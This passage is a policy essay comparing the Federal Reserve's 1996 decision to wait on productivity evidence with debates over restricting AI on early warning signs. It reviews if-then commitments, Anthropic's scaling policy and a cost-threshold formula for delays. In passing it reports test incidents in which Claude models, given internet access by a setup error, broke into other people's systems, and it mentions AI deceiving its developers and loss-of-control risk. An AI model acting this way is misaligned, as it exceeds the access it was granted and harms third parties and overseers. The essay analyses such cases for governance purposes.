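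They list 15 such goals, including government registration of advanced models, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had met nine in full and five in part, while the United Kingdom had met one.

Their best argument concerns what companies write down. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about recording dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in court. Without a duty to document risks, a company is safer having no record that it knew about them. The American productivity case was different because the Bureau of Labor Statistics kept collecting figures while the FOMC waited, so waiting brought better evidence. A government that waits for AI companies to volunteer their worst findings may learn very little.

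Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. Interested parties can abuse a demand for evidence in this way, but people also make the demand honestly and are sometimes right. Charles Wilson, the American defence secretary, was right to be sceptical about the bomber gap in 1956.

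### Building the evidence first

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. It recommends that policymakers treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to find out more. An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), called for more transparency from developers, more monitoring of AI after release, and a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

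Casper and colleagues called the 2024 paper's milestones unworkably vague and pointed out that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. That is a good reason to read the paper carefully, but the two sides agree that developers should reveal more and that rules that are hard to reverse should meet a higher bar. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it stops a company from releasing something.

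California has followed roughly this path. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The state later passed SB 53, a process rule in Casper and colleagues' terms, which requires leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Much of this consists of "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical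 expertise in government. *Radical Optionality* starts from the expectation that AI as significant as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, but it also recommends building the government's capacity now and keeping options open.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled out an impact. They also argue that a badly misaligned system would never gain much power, because it would fail simpler tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

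The incidents of 2026 partly support that argument, because the misbehaviour showed up during tests. But the argument also relies on organisations granting access carefully, and the incidents weaken that assumption. In the four Claude break-ins, a setup error had given the models internet access that nobody had decided to grant.

Scholars also disagree about whether experts can settle these questions. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* urges policymakers to help form a scientific consensus. Narayanan, a co-author of the Science paper, wrote with Kapoor that consensus is unlikely because the two camps see the world too differently. The FOMC never reached consensus on productivity either, yet nearly all its voters agreed to wait. A shared theory may therefore matter less than a shared view of the downsides of each choice.

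### Committing in advance to triggers

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed a way to act without settling the argument. A developer promises to put certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not in place. The paper's main example was a model whose advice could give someone with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store its weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them.

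The idea could appeal both to people who thought the danger was close and to people who thought it would never come, since the second group expected it to require little more than testing. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. He hoped companies would try them out, industry standards would follow, and regulators would then adopt the ones that worked. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic.

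Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). Activating the trigger in May 2025 changed what Anthropic did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many busy departments to cooperate on filters against weapons advice. He thinks the company would not otherwise have made the model as hard to trick.

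The policy was less effective at persuading others. More than nine months after adding the protections, and after paying for a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high (Anthropic, 2026). Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are available before they finish. American productivity figures were also slow to show change in the 1990s, though the economy changed more slowly than AI models do.

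The next set of triggers caused more trouble. Karnofsky thought they implied protecting model weights from the best-equipped governments, and a RAND study had concluded that security of that standard was "currently not possible". Declaring that a model had met these triggers would therefore have meant pausing, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not met them, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. In February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause even if competitors did not. It now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and presents the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry.

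Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, at first disliked the change but later partly accepted it. The old promise had always had an escape clause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Nine months later Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but no preset trigger required the delay.

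A trigger that required extra filters worked, while one that required a long pause was dropped before anyone reached it. People are more willing to admit that a condition has been met when the first consequence is small. The FOMC had this advantage, since a bad inflation figure required an interest rate change of at most a quarter of a point. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little evidence, beyond the companies' own accounts, of how well such practices work, so it is also unclear how much the existing policies achieve.

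*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this idea to promises that people might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list. The argument is flawed because anyone who writes a trigger after the event can choose one that has already been met. Still, it is fair to ask people who reject a pause what they would have to observe to change their minds.

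### Where the comparison with 1996 breaks down

The Federal Reserve's decision differs from a decision to restrict AI in six ways that affect how much either camp can learn from it.

| | Federal Reserve, September 1996 | Restricting AI on early signs |
|---|---|---|
| What acting on the suspicion does | Leaves an interest rate alone | Stops or burdens something people want to do |
| How easily it can be undone | At the next meeting | Within days for a filter, perhaps years for a law |
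| The worse error | Higher inflation, then harsher rate rises | A catastrophe, possibly a permanent one |
| Feedback | New inflation figures every month | Test results and incidents, perhaps no warning of the worst harm |
| Who supplies the signs | Many firms, mostly users of the technology | A few developers, their staff and outside testers |
| Who can act | One committee for the whole country | No single company or government |

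Restricting AI burdens people who have done no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they set a higher bar for measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people other than those who would do the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Their principle is reasonable, but central banks restrain millions of people on contested forecasts whenever they raise interest rates. They can do so legitimately because legislatures gave them the power and can take it away. A regulator that could delay an AI model would need a similar mandate, which is a good argument against relying on emergency orders.

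Some AI measures are as easy to undo as a rate change, but some failures to act can't be undone. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't be recalled after its release, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Laws are harder to reverse than company policies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

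The worst possible error is also larger for AI than it was for Greenspan. The economy could have recovered from his mistake, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Needless restrictions on AI can also do lasting damage, by delaying medical advances or letting a few companies dominate the market.

Slow feedback makes a good safety record less reassuring. Casper and colleagues cite Challenger, the American space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Even if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 39% chance of surviving the first nine. Years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the risk is low. Smaller incidents give some feedback before a large one, so requiring companies to report them provides some of what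 monthly inflation figures gave the FOMC.

AI developers' interests are harder to judge than those of Greenspan's informants. A company may call its model safe to help sell it, or dangerous to advertise its power or to argue for rules that would burden smaller rivals. The most useful reports are those that go against the company's interests, such as Anthropic's account of its own models breaking into other people's systems. A statement should count for as little as Khrushchev's boast about missile production if the speaker would have made it whether or not the danger was real.

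The last difference may be the hardest to overcome. When the FOMC sets a rate, no American bank can opt out, but a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. Countries face the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest. They add that international agreements also have drawbacks, including long negotiations and less room for countries to experiment. Encryption is a more encouraging comparison, because an organisation that replaces its old codes protects its own secrets even if nobody else does. Resilience has the same advantage, since a hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever the AI companies agree.

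### Can Greenspan's precedent support caution?

People usually cite the 1996 decision as a reason not to curb AI investment, as Karl Smith does in his CSIS article. Smith adds that good central bankers need to look at what is happening in the economy as well as at trendlines.

The advice to act before the statistics confirm a shift applies equally to the dangers of AI. An official who looks beyond the statistics in 2026 will see programmers working much faster and models taking harmful actions that nobody approved. Someone who accepts executives' reports of productivity gains before the figures confirm them can't reject reports of dangerous behaviour just because no injury statistics exist. The reports of dangerous behaviour are arguably better evidence, since they rest on transcripts of what the models did.

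But trusting early signs doesn't settle how to respond to them, and Greenspan's record includes both restraint and permission. The FOMC raised its rate in 1994, held it in 1996 and cut it in 1998. Smith calls the 1994 rises slow and steady, although the rate doubled in about a year. If anything, 1994 is the closer precedent for AI risk, because the committee restrained people to prevent a harm that had not appeared. It could do so with some confidence because inflation had followed many earlier booms. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

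Smith's case also concerns interest rates, which have little to do with safety rules. The Federal Reserve could keep borrowing cheap for data centres while a regulator required developers to run tests before releasing each AI model.

### When a delay is worth its cost

The threshold rule from the earlier cases can be adapted to a delay, such as a wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Let the delay cost D, whether or not the danger is real. Let p be the probability of a loss L if nobody acts, and let r be the share of that loss that the delay would remove. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the delay pays when

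p > D / (r × L)

This matches the earlier rule if the loss from a false alarm is D and the loss from a late response is rL − D. The table gives the thresholds when D is 1.

| Share of the loss removed (r) | Threshold if L = 1,000 | Threshold if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10% | never pays |
| 0.001 | never pays | never pays |

If the possible loss is 1,000 and a delay costs 1, a delay that removes a tenth of the loss is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the delay removes only a hundredth, the probability has to be above 10%. Public arguments about AI are mostly about the probability, p, but the share of the loss that a delay removes, r, matters just as much and is easier to investigate. A developer can be asked what it will do during the wait and what that work would have caught in the past. Suppose a 90-day wait with no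 set task removes a hundredth of the loss, while the same wait with a thorough search of test transcripts removes a tenth. Adding the search costs little and lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%.

Acting alone raises the threshold. Suppose a delay by every leading developer would remove a tenth of the loss, and one company accounts for a fifth of the danger. If only that company waits, r is 0.02 and the threshold is 5%. If it also loses customers, so that D doubles, the threshold is 10%.

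Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions on who gets powerful AI can delay access by only a few months, because competitors and open-weight models soon catch up. Even a short delay can be worthwhile. If a restriction keeps a dangerous tool from criminals for six months of the five years in which they would have used it, it prevents about a tenth of the harm. But if the danger is a single attack that the attacker postpones, the restriction prevents nothing unless defenders use the time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access for defenders can help. They also admit that governments have done little of the work that resilience requires, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. Restricting access and doing this work are therefore more useful together than separately.

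### Losses so large that they justify anything

The formula's weakness is that a large enough assumed loss can justify acting against almost any imagined disaster. If L is a million and r is 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and hardly anyone can be sure that a disaster they have just imagined is less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinities tend to give absurd results. They also doubt that anyone can estimate p. Insurers have records of past car accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but AI risk has no similar past events and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

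A large loss L does not justify a measure by itself, because the signs must also raise the probability of that loss and the measure must work. One can also imagine a disaster caused by restricting AI, in which the delay lets a hostile government build a dominant AI first. If both probabilities are guesses of about the same size, the formula supports neither policy until some evidence favours one of them. If a restriction has a 2% chance of preventing the loss and a 2% chance of causing an equal one, r is zero, and no value of L makes the restriction worthwhile.

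The signs of 2026 meet the first condition to some extent. Suppose an official thinks that break-ins like those in Anthropic's tests would occur 80% of the time if a serious loss of control were on the way, and 40% of the time if it were not. Seeing them doubles the odds that one is on the way, so an official who started at 3% should move to about 6%. That is above the lone company's threshold of 5% but below the threshold of the company that requires 10%.

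This reply is a working rule, not a proof. According to the formula, someone who sincerely starts with a 0.1% probability of a loss of a million should act without any new evidence. But an institution that followed this advice would have to respond to every catastrophe anyone could describe. Requiring evidence protects it from that, but also means it will miss a danger that gives no warning.

Officials whose estimates of p range from almost nothing to 20% can still choose low-cost measures. If an incident-reporting rule costs a hundredth as much as the delay and removes a hundredth of the loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. This is why people who disagree sharply about AI often support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research funding, which have a small D and are therefore worthwhile under most people's estimates of p. A ban on releasing a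 model has a large D, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whose estimate of p is right.

### A procedure for an institution

An institution that suspects a technology shift, or a danger from one, could work through seven steps.

1. **Record the suspicion, with a date and a probability.** The Federal Reserve's transcripts let outsiders count its wrong suspicions about productivity as well as the right one.
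2. **Work out how long the usual evidence would take to arrive.** Productivity data alone would have needed about nine years to confirm the shift of the 1990s. If the decision can't wait that long, weak figures are a poor reason to do nothing.
3. **Trace each report to its source and ask what the source gains from being believed.** The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles needed this check. Reports of failure deserve as much effort as reports of success.
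4. **Look for a cheap test that could prove the suspicion wrong.** The Air Ministry borrowed a BBC transmitter before it spent £10,000 on radar. People outside the institution should see the result too, which Congress could not do with the U-2 photographs.
5. **Estimate what each possible measure costs and how much of the loss it would prevent.** In the swine flu campaign of 1976, this would have meant costing the vaccine's production and its injection separately.
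6. **Begin with steps that are easy to undo, and name the observations that would strengthen or end them.** Greenspan suggested such conditions for the 2001 tax cuts, and Congress left them out. The first consequence should be small enough that people will admit the condition has been met, which was the trouble with Anthropic's promise to pause.
7. **Judge the decision later by what people knew when they made it.** The quiet New Year of 2000 could not show whether the computer repairs had been necessary, but a record of how many faults engineers found, and how serious they were, could have.
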